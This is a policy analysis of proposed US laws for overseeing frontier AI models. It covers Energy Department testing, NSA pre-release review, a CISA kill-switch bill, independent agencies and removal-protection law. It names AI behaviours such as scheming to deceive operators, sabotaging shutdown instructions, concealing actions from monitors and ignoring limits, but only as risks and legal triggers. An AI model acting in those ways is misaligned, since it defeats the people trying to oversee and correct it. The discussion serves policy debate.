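Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, but S. 2938 has no revenue or spending test, so every developer of a covered system has the same duties. The Secretary could propose a looser or stricter definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution.

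A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start a training run. It must take part in the program and hand over whatever the Secretary asks for, including code, training data and model weights. The program's testers would attack the model with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past its safeguards) at least as good as those they expect in the real world. They would then estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident" and send the developer a formal report.

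The bill's list of adverse incidents is much broader than the FRONTIER Act's idea of catastrophe. It includes use of a model as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets, subjects on which nuclear laboratories have no special knowledge. Some of the drafting is loose. For example, loss of control covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its operator's instructions. This would include a customer service program that answered in French after its operator told it to use English.

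A developer that refuses to take part may not deploy its model, meaning it may not give anyone outside the company access to it, including by publishing the weights. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum ordinary fine under the FRONTIER Act. S. 2938 sets no maximum, so larger offenders could be fined more, but the bill does not explain how to set the amount.

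The bill requires a developer to take part in testing in order to deploy a model, but the model does not have to pass. A developer that had supplied everything the testers asked for could release a model even if they found that it gave real help in making a nerve agent. The program would recommend ways to contain the danger, but the department could not enforce them. The bill also sets no deadline for a test, and it does not settle whether a developer that releases a model halfway through testing is still taking part. An official could argue that the developer is not, which would allow the department to hold up a release indefinitely. The developer could answer that it had met every request.

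This makes the scheme weaker than the "pre-market approvals" that Biometric Update describes in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reads the bill more closely. It finds no power of regulatory oversight, but calls the duty to provide information, backed by fines, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. The department would have to take testers and computing time from its other work.

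The sponsors do intend the scheme to grow. Within 360 days of enactment the Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. If the program opened on the last permitted day, that would leave about nine months of testing to draw on. The plan must:

- recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements;
- outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing;
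- suggest what money is necessary, and whether a new office or a new agency should do the work;
- set out options for dealing with any imminent danger that the tests reveal.

The program must also prepare options, including nationalization, for the arrival of "artificial superintelligence", which the bill defines as a system that could work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that get around human control. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 is therefore best understood as a way to gather evidence before Congress chooses a regulator, and the Energy Department could recommend a different regulator for the job.

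Testing before release also misses dangers that appear only in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, wants lawmakers to combine testing with reporting of harmful events after release, but S. 2938 creates no standing duty to report them. The Senate has not moved the bill since referring it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

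The earlier Department of Energy AI Act would have funded AI research and risk evaluation, but it would not have required any company to submit a model. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, at least eight research centers, at least 500 new researchers and a program to evaluate AI risks, including malware, deception of human operators, autonomous action against human intentions and help with nuclear weapons. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the proposal to July 2024 and lists it as defunct. An Energy Department regulator would need both the money in this bill and the legal powers in S. 2938.

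### Review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment, before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. According to MeriTalk, the reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

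A review lasts 30 days, and the agency can extend it once by another 30 (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). After that, the developer can generally deploy only if it implements the NSA's recommendations. This is far stronger than S. 2938 and close to licensing.

Unlike under a licensing system, the developer may deploy the model if the government does not finish its review in the time allowed. For example, if a developer submits a model on March 1 and the NSA uses its extension, the review period ends on April 30. If the review is still unfinished on May 1, the developer can release the model, even if the reviewers have begun to see something alarming.

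This rule protects companies from an agency that stalls, and it gives the NSA a reason to hurry. But it also lets developers deploy models that the agency lacked the staff to review in time. If developers submitted 24 new and modified models in a year, and each review took the full 60 days, the agency would have to run about four reviews at a time throughout the year. A cluster of releases in one month could overwhelm it. Congress could reduce the danger by combining this bill with the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency order could hold back a model that looked dangerous when the review period ended. But to issue that order, the Secretary of Commerce would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the unfinished review was supposed to provide that evidence.

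Gottheimer argues that review should be mandatory because the developers who most need it may be the least willing to accept it. Under the president's June 2026 order on advanced AI, companies can choose whether to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he accepts that good actors cooperated with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but he doubts that everyone will. His argument supports any mandatory review, including one at Commerce. The case for the NSA in particular depends on its secret knowledge.

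### A shutdown power at Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in July with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

The bill covers a system only if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, and the company that offers it to others, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Both tests could let dangerous systems through. If the price of computing halved, a developer could use twice as much before the bill applied. And a model that went on sale this year earned nothing last year, so a company could argue that its newest and most capable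 system falls outside the law. CISA could close both gaps, because it must update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year thereafter. Unlike the officials under the FRONTIER Act, it could move the thresholds in either direction.

CISA's rules would require each covered company to keep the technical means to stop its model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. The agency must also consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to an older version. Milder measures matter because customers may rely on a model. The export controls on Mythos and Fable took both models offline worldwide for 18 days in June, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

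A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, against 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Four kinds of event count:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend;
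- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident has occurred, the department can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed the order. CISA then checks that the company has complied, by inspection if necessary.

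The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, apparently without waiting for the Secretary. A developer would wait much longer to reach a judge under the FRONTIER Act. But a Homeland Security order has no expiry date, while a provisional order from Commerce lapses after 45 days at most. Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for defying an order.

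The trigger would let Homeland Security act against a model that hid its actions from monitors, even if nobody was hurt, but not on a forecast of harm. If a laboratory showed that a model on public sale could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the department would have no incident to respond to until someone used such a weapon or the model itself misbehaved.

Some of the bill's supporters describe it as broader than its text. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only among the factors CISA must consider when writing the rules on shutdown capability. The announcement also presents the bill as an answer to the "awkward" use of export law against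 Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Having such abilities is not a covered incident, so the bill's power would not have replaced export law in that case. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which complicates applying it to the Hugging Face breach that its sponsors cite. Shutdown mechanisms also cannot reach copies of a model that users have already downloaded.

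The same announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut models down. The poll is much stronger evidence of support for the switch than for giving Homeland Security control of it. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, Broadband Breakfast reported.

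How much the choice among the three bills matters depends on when a danger comes to light:

| Situation | S. 2938 (Energy) | American AI Security Act (NSA) | AI Kill Switch Act (Homeland Security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release show that a model helps with a biological weapon | The department reports the danger; the developer may still release the model | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations, if the review finishes on time | No power to stop the release |
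| A released model hides its actions from monitors, and nobody is hurt | The department can demand information | No new review until the developer substantially modifies the model | The department can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| A developer uses a model only inside the company | The developer must take part and hand over materials on request | No review until the developer plans to release the model | No power, because the company does not offer the model to others |

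### What the departments have done so far

The Energy Department has the clearest record of working with AI developers. In 2024 Anthropic gave the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, access to its Claude models in a top-secret environment, where officials checked whether the models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers without revealing secrets. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests on invented conversations.

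This is good evidence that secret knowledge can improve a commercial safeguard without leaving the government. It is weaker evidence for a regulator, because Anthropic volunteered and reported the accuracy figure itself.

The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023, and its early guidance dealt with protecting AI systems from intruders. Two bills would extend that work. In June 2025, Rep. Josh Gottheimer and three House colleagues proposed an NSA "AI security playbook" for defending American technology against foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). A Senate counterpart from Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the agency identify weaknesses in advanced AI and advise on preventing theft (ExecutiveGov, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*).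 Guarding a model's weights takes different skills from judging what the model can do, so this experience only partly prepares the NSA for the reviews in the American AI Security Act.

CISA's experience is in responding to attacks. In 2024 it ran an exercise in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to a cyber incident involving AI. CISA is much bigger than CAISI. MeriTalk reported that in November Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA. But their AI item, at least $5 million, would fund tests of civilian agencies' own defenses, not oversight of developers.

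The departments have also lent their expertise to the Commerce Department's testers. In November 2024 the Commerce Department brought the Energy Department, ten national laboratories, the NSA and CISA into a task force on the national security risks of AI, chaired by the AI Safety Institute. The Great American AI Act draft would have gone further by having the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a shared testbed program, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If the Commerce Department can borrow the expertise it needs, the case for moving the regulator to a security department is much weaker. But borrowed staff still answer to their home department, which can recall them when its own work becomes urgent.

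### Clearances and secrecy

Gottheimer accepts that outside testing organizations can help developers, but told an audience in November that they lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The point about clearances is the weaker one, because the government decides who gets them. Contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories, and many of their employees hold clearances. S. 2938 itself calls for classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible. Classified testing could also be voluntary, as in a bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) that would let companies agree to classified or unclassified evaluations. The point about capacity is stronger, though a government agency with no new money would also lack capacity.

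Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. S. 2938 sends the test reports to the developers and the oversight plan to Congress. No clause in the bill requires the department to publish its results, although Blumenthal said the program would give the public the information it needs to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from federal, state and local open-records laws. Without access to the results, an outside scientist could not check whether a test measured what the testers thought it did. The existing federal review of models has already raised this concern. In mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had not released its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

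Publishing a test of whether a model will help with weapons could teach attackers what to ask, so there is good reason to keep the questions and the model's answers secret. That does not justify hiding how many tests the agency ran, what kinds of danger it looked for, or whether the developer fixed the problems it found. Congressional committees and outside experts with security clearances could review what stays secret.

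### Loss of control

None of the three departments developed to deal with AI models that deceive their developers or escape from their test environments, since such models are neither weapons nor foreign enemies. Congress can add this problem to a department's duties, as S. 2938 and the AI Kill Switch Act do, but it is harder to supply the necessary skills by statute. Work on loss of control requires people who study how training shapes a model's behavior, and experience with warheads or foreign networks does little to prepare someone for it.

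Security officials can answer in part that a model out of control would probably do its damage through hacking, and that the NSA can measure how well a model hacks. But a test of hacking ability does not show whether a model will attack when nobody has asked it to. A model that hacks only moderately well but ignores its limits may be more dangerous than an expert hacker that respects them. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act lists only the cyber and weapons abilities, so a reviewer could complete every check it mentions without examining whether a model respects its limits.

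### Departments that buy and build AI

These departments also want to use the technology. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly for intelligence and warfighting, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) in *AI*. An NSA reviewer might have to recommend delaying a model that colleagues were waiting to use. The NSA has another conflict because a model that is good at finding software flaws is both a danger to the public and a valuable tool for an agency that spies on foreign networks. Reviewers could also face pressure to rule against a developer that refused to sell to the military.

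The Energy Department is less exposed to the second pressure, but it also builds AI models. The Department of Energy AI Act would have had it develop "best-in-class" models and partner with private companies while it evaluated AI's risks. Homeland Security has the weakest conflict of interest of the three departments but also the least experience testing models.

An agency that uses a model has good reason to look for faults that would hurt it, such as leaking secrets or disobeying orders. That incentive is less reassuring when a model serves the agency well but endangers everyone else. The American AI Security Act deals with part of the problem by having Commerce write the rules, so that the NSA would not set the standard it applies. A stricter separation would keep the secret tests in the laboratories and the NSA but give the decision to an official whose department neither buys nor builds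 the models.

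## An independent agency

An agency outside every existing department would neither buy nor build AI models, and it would have no industry to promote. Its supporters argue that an official whose own success depends on growth always has a reason to allow a risky model's release. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $20 billion in its first year, and tests suggest a small chance that the model will help someone cause a disaster. If officials hold the model back, the lost revenue appears at once in the company's accounts and perhaps in the national growth figures, but if their decision prevents a disaster, nothing visible happens.

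A president's decision about a model may depend on things other than the danger it poses. A strong economy helps before an election, the armed forces may want the model, and the company's owners may be friends or enemies of the president. A president could restrict a company too much out of hostility or too little out of friendship.

Congress can address the first of these conflicts of interest by keeping the regulator out of any department that promotes the industry. To address the second, it has to limit the president's control over the regulator. It has usually done this through removal protection, a statutory limit on the president's power to dismiss an agency's head. An agency can have one kind of independence without the other. The Environmental Protection Agency belongs to no department, yet the president can dismiss its administrator at any time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission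 is inside the Energy Department, but its statute lets the president dismiss a member only for cause.

The first conflict is clear at Commerce, whose primary mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Transformer reports that this conflict has led some lawmakers to discuss moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department. But the Energy and Defense Departments build or use AI themselves, so moving it to either would replace one conflict with another.

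### Proposals for a new body

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in September 2023, produced the earliest detailed design in this debate. Their framework called for an independent oversight body to run a licensing system. Companies developing sophisticated models, or models for high-risk situations, would have to register with this body, according to Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could audit companies that applied for licenses. People harmed by an AI system could also sue the company, as Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the regulator.

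The framework would have licensed developers if they managed their risks and complied with audits (AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*). This suggests that a company in good standing could release a new model without a separate permit. The framework described the body as independent but left open who would appoint its leaders and when a president could dismiss them, so it is unclear how independent the body would have been.

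In June 2023 the executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to check how people use AI and to license the software, according to CSET. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). When he and Hawley introduced S. 2938 two years later, they gave the testing to the Energy Department and put off the choice of a permanent regulator. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

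The same month, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar called for a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose rules would end their proposed pause. After the pause, nobody could deploy an advanced system without federal approval. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Because the definition includes systems that only match human performance, the ban could cover models already on the market, depending on which tasks count.

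MeriTalk reported that the new agency would have cabinet rank. That would separate it from Commerce and give its head direct access to the president, but the president can fire cabinet secretaries at any time. A president who opposed the law could appoint a secretary who approved everything.

The smallest step toward separation is in the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) permits the Secretary of Commerce to study moving CAISI out of NIST but does not require it, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study. The study would consider moving the center to another agency in the department or creating a new agency for it there, and would recommend any further powers and money it should have. The bill sets no deadline for starting the study, but Congress would receive it within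 30 days of its completion.

Neither option would take the center out of Commerce. The bill tells the center both to measure the risks of AI systems and to support continued American leadership in developing them. It gives the director no power to regulate, and it forbids any federal or state government to use what a company shares with the center to regulate that company's related activities. If Congress later made the center a regulator but kept this clause, the center might be unable to act on what companies had shown its own testers.

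| Proposal | Outside a department that promotes the industry? | President's control over the head |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Yes, in its own department | Direct, as over any cabinet secretary |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | No; CAISI would leave NIST but stay in Commerce | Through the Secretary of Commerce |
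| H.R. 9363, 2026 | No; the optional study covers only moves within Commerce | Through the Secretary of Commerce |

### How Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has separated promoters from regulators before. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two duties, to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its reactors. By the early 1970s many critics thought the AEC was putting promotion ahead of safety. Their best evidence concerned emergency core cooling systems, which must flood a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. At public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified about doubts that the systems would work, and critics accused the commission of keeping those doubts quiet.

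In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the AEC. It gave licensing and safety to a new five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons work to an agency that joined the new Department of Energy in 1977. The conflict of interest was one motive, and another was that the White House and Congress wanted a single agency for energy research after the oil embargo of 1973.

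The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, along with their rules and habits. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The commission reported that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

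The problem remained two decades later. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio put off a safety inspection until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC had no legal duty to promote nuclear power, but its officials dealt with the same companies every day and knew what a shutdown would cost them.

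Other critics think the separation made the NRC too cautious, because an agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but not for plants that never get built. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Congress accepted part of this complaint in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

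The long gap in approvals is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it looks. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates rose, and construction costs ran far over budget. Utilities canceled dozens of plants and for many years applied for no new ones, so the NRC had little to approve. Some of the extra cost came from safety requirements after Three Mile Island, but the history does not show how much of the extra cost came from separating regulation from promotion. An agency with both duties would also have faced public pressure to tighten the rules after a meltdown.

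An AI agency could have both faults. It would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them would come from the developers and hope to return. It would also take the blame for any catastrophe it failed to prevent, which could make it too cautious. Excessive caution could do harm faster than in nuclear power, where a plant takes years to build, because a six-month delay can use up much of an AI model's commercial life and give a foreign competitor time to catch up.

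### The Minerals Management Service after Deepwater Horizon

The Interior Department offers a closer parallel to moving an office within Commerce. In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties and enforced safety on the rigs. More drilling brought in more revenue, and strict safety inspections could slow drilling. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees in an MMS royalty office had accepted gifts from oil companies and had used drugs and had sex with industry staff. The misconduct showed how close the agency had come to the companies, though it concerned revenue rather than safety inspections.

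On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) split into three parts, one for leasing, one for safety and one for revenue. He did not need a new statute, because a secretary's order had created the MMS. The department completed the split in October 2011.

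All three offices stayed in the Interior Department, and the heads of leasing and safety still reported to the same assistant secretary. In January 2011, a national commission on the spill had recommended an independent safety agency within the department, but Congress did not create one. The agency would have had a technically qualified director with a fixed term, so that a secretary who wanted more drilling could not easily pressure the inspectors.

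In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The bureau's investigators still used procedures written before the disaster. The split gave safety officials their own budget and chain of command, but they still needed better procedures and people trained to use them. No blowout of similar size occurred in American waters in the following decade. But such disasters are rare, and the government and industry changed equipment and drilling rules in the same years, so the absence of another is weak evidence about the effect of the split.

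A standalone agency within Commerce, the bolder of the two options in H.R. 9363, would resemble the bureau that Salazar created at the Interior Department. Its head could refuse requests from Commerce's trade or export officials but would still answer to a secretary responsible for growth. If Interior's experience is a guide, the new agency would gain little unless Congress also gave it a separate staff and a protected budget and required it to publish its findings.

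### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of a century, lawmakers who wanted an agency to be independent of the White House modeled it on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's five members serve seven-year terms, and under its statute the president could dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed commissioner William Humphrey without giving such a reason. The Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), holding that Congress could limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners because the agency's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning close to lawmaking and judging.

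President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The Court held that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, when it enforces them in its own proceedings and when it sues companies in federal court.

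An AI agency with a licensing system would need at least the first of these powers and probably the others. It would write rules for developers, decide who may release a model, and take action against those who break the rules. After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly cannot stop a president from firing the head of such an agency, or the members of a commission that runs it. Congress may still create the agency outside Commerce, which would keep it independent of that department's work promoting industry.

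The one high-level exception so far is the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that presidents did not fully control. The Court's reasoning rests on history rather than on the need for expertise, and an AI regulator has no such predecessor. Its supporters could still argue that technical judgments about models need as much distance from elections as interest rates do.

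Congress is more likely to succeed in protecting an official from removal if the official has less power. *Slaughter* leaves open whether Congress can protect officials at bodies with "investigative and informative" functions that help it legislate. An office that tested models with the developers' consent and reported its results to Congress might qualify. If the office could force a company to hand over a model, the government would have a strong argument that the office was executing the law against a private party, which the Court treats as executive power.

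Congress could also try to protect lower-ranking officers from removal. The Court has twice let it restrict the removal of certain "inferior officers", who work under a superior whom the president appoints. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court did not expressly address these officers in *Slaughter*, though its reasoning puts the older rulings in doubt. Under those rulings, protection is also easier to justify for officers with limited duties and no authority over policy. A chief tester who measured what models can do would fit that description better than the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, who would write binding rules.

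Congress can also make it harder for an agency to act without broad agreement. It could require Senate confirmation of the agency's leaders, a quorum (a minimum number of members present), or a supermajority vote. Such rules protect companies from abuse of the agency's power better than they protect the public from its failure to use that power. Suppose an AI commission had five members, at most three from the president's party, and needed four votes to restrict a model. A president who wanted to punish a disfavored developer would need at least one vote from outside the party. But a president who wanted no restrictions could dismiss the members from outside the party and leave their seats empty, and the commission would then have too few members to restrict any model.

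If Congress wrote removal protection into an AI statute anyway, a court would probably strike down that clause and leave the rest in force, as the Supreme Court has done with other agencies. Legislators who had agreed to a powerful regulator only because it would be independent would then have given the same powers to the president. They could guard against this by providing that the agency loses its strongest powers if a court strikes down its removal protection. But that would leave a weaker regulator, perhaps at a time when the danger is growing.

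### Why the grant of power must be clear

A new agency would also have to show that Congress gave it each power it used. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance.

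A rule requiring a license to release a frontier model would almost certainly meet that description. If a statute told an agency only to "promote the safe development" of AI, a court would probably reject such a rule, however good the agency's evidence was. The FRONTIER Act's clause on "circumstances mandating corrective action" carries the same risk. An official who read it as a power to order repairs would have to persuade a judge that Congress meant to grant that power. Clear drafting matters less for technical findings, because judges still usually defer to the agency on those.

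Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* notes that the Court has also limited agencies' power to have in-house judges decide complaints. An AI statute would be safer from legal challenge if, like the FRONTIER Act, it left fines to the federal courts.

### Democratic control and speed

Opponents of insulation argue that voters cannot dismiss a commissioner, so they must be able to hold the president responsible for what the commissioner does. In *Slaughter* the Court wrote, "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." It added that officials who escape the president's control often become more dependent on Congress. An AI agency would depend on a few committees for its annual funding, and a large developer can lobby a committee as easily as it can lobby the White House.

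Defenders reply that an elected Congress would create the agency and could abolish it. The president would still choose its leaders and could dismiss them for neglect or misconduct. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of turning the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). On this view, a president who dismisses a regulator for enforcing an AI safety statute overrides a democratic decision.

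The reply is more convincing for findings than for decisions. Whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is a question of fact, and voters gain nothing if a president can change the answer. But an elected official has a better claim than a panel of experts to decide how much risk the country should bear, such as whether to give up a $20 billion product to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Congress could separate the two by protecting the testers from dismissal, requiring them to publish what they safely can, and leaving any order to withhold a product to someone the president can dismiss. This arrangement would also fit the law after *Slaughter* better than a protected licensing commission would.

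Insulation can also slow an agency down. The Congressional Research Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. The NRC had a version of this problem at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman authority to act alone in an emergency. Similarly, the chair of an AI commission could issue a short-term order, and the full commission could vote on whether to extend it.

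The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes giving experts more direct access to the president to speed up the government's response. An enlarged CAISI would stay in Commerce, but its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of National Security Council committees. Within hours, a warning could reach someone able to act on it, though the director would still depend on the president being willing to listen.

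Setting up a new agency also takes time, though less if it can take over existing staff. The NRC opened about three months after President Ford signed the law that created it, because the AEC's regulators changed employers. Interior took about 17 months to finish dividing the MMS. CAISI's testers could move to an AI agency in the same way the AEC's regulators moved to the NRC, but the agency would still have to write its rules. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would cover that time, but every delay in opening the department would extend the pause. Senators who wanted a longer pause could refuse to confirm anyone to run the department.

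## Federal testing without a regulator

Another group wants the government to test frontier models but would not let any agency, old or new, license them. Federal experts would test models by agreement with developers and advise the developers on the dangers. Prosecutors and courts would deal with anyone who caused harm. The Trump administration has mostly taken this position. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, and warned against smothering the industry in bureaucracy. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says the country leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

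### The case against licensing

An official who licenses models has to decide which ones are safe enough, and there is no agreed standard for that decision. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Without a standard, a licensing official would have to guess, and politics could influence the guess as easily as evidence. A tester doesn't need such a standard. If a model breaks into 30 of 100 practice networks, the tester can report the number and leave others to judge whether it is too high.

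People who favor licensing argue that if nobody can measure the danger, a company should wait until somebody can. Defenders of voluntary testing reply that the wait might never end, because no test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They add that officials would learn from testing how to write a sensible standard later. This is a good reply as long as developers give testers access to their models.

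Rules can also lock today's methods into law. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by 10^26 computing operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), while the European Union presumes a systemic risk at a tenth of that. Both figures measure computing rather than what a model can do. Under the June order, officials test a model's abilities instead, and they can move the threshold as their tests improve. But this is mainly an argument against putting numbers in statutes, because Congress could tell a regulator to set thresholds by ability and revise them, though each revision would take a rulemaking.

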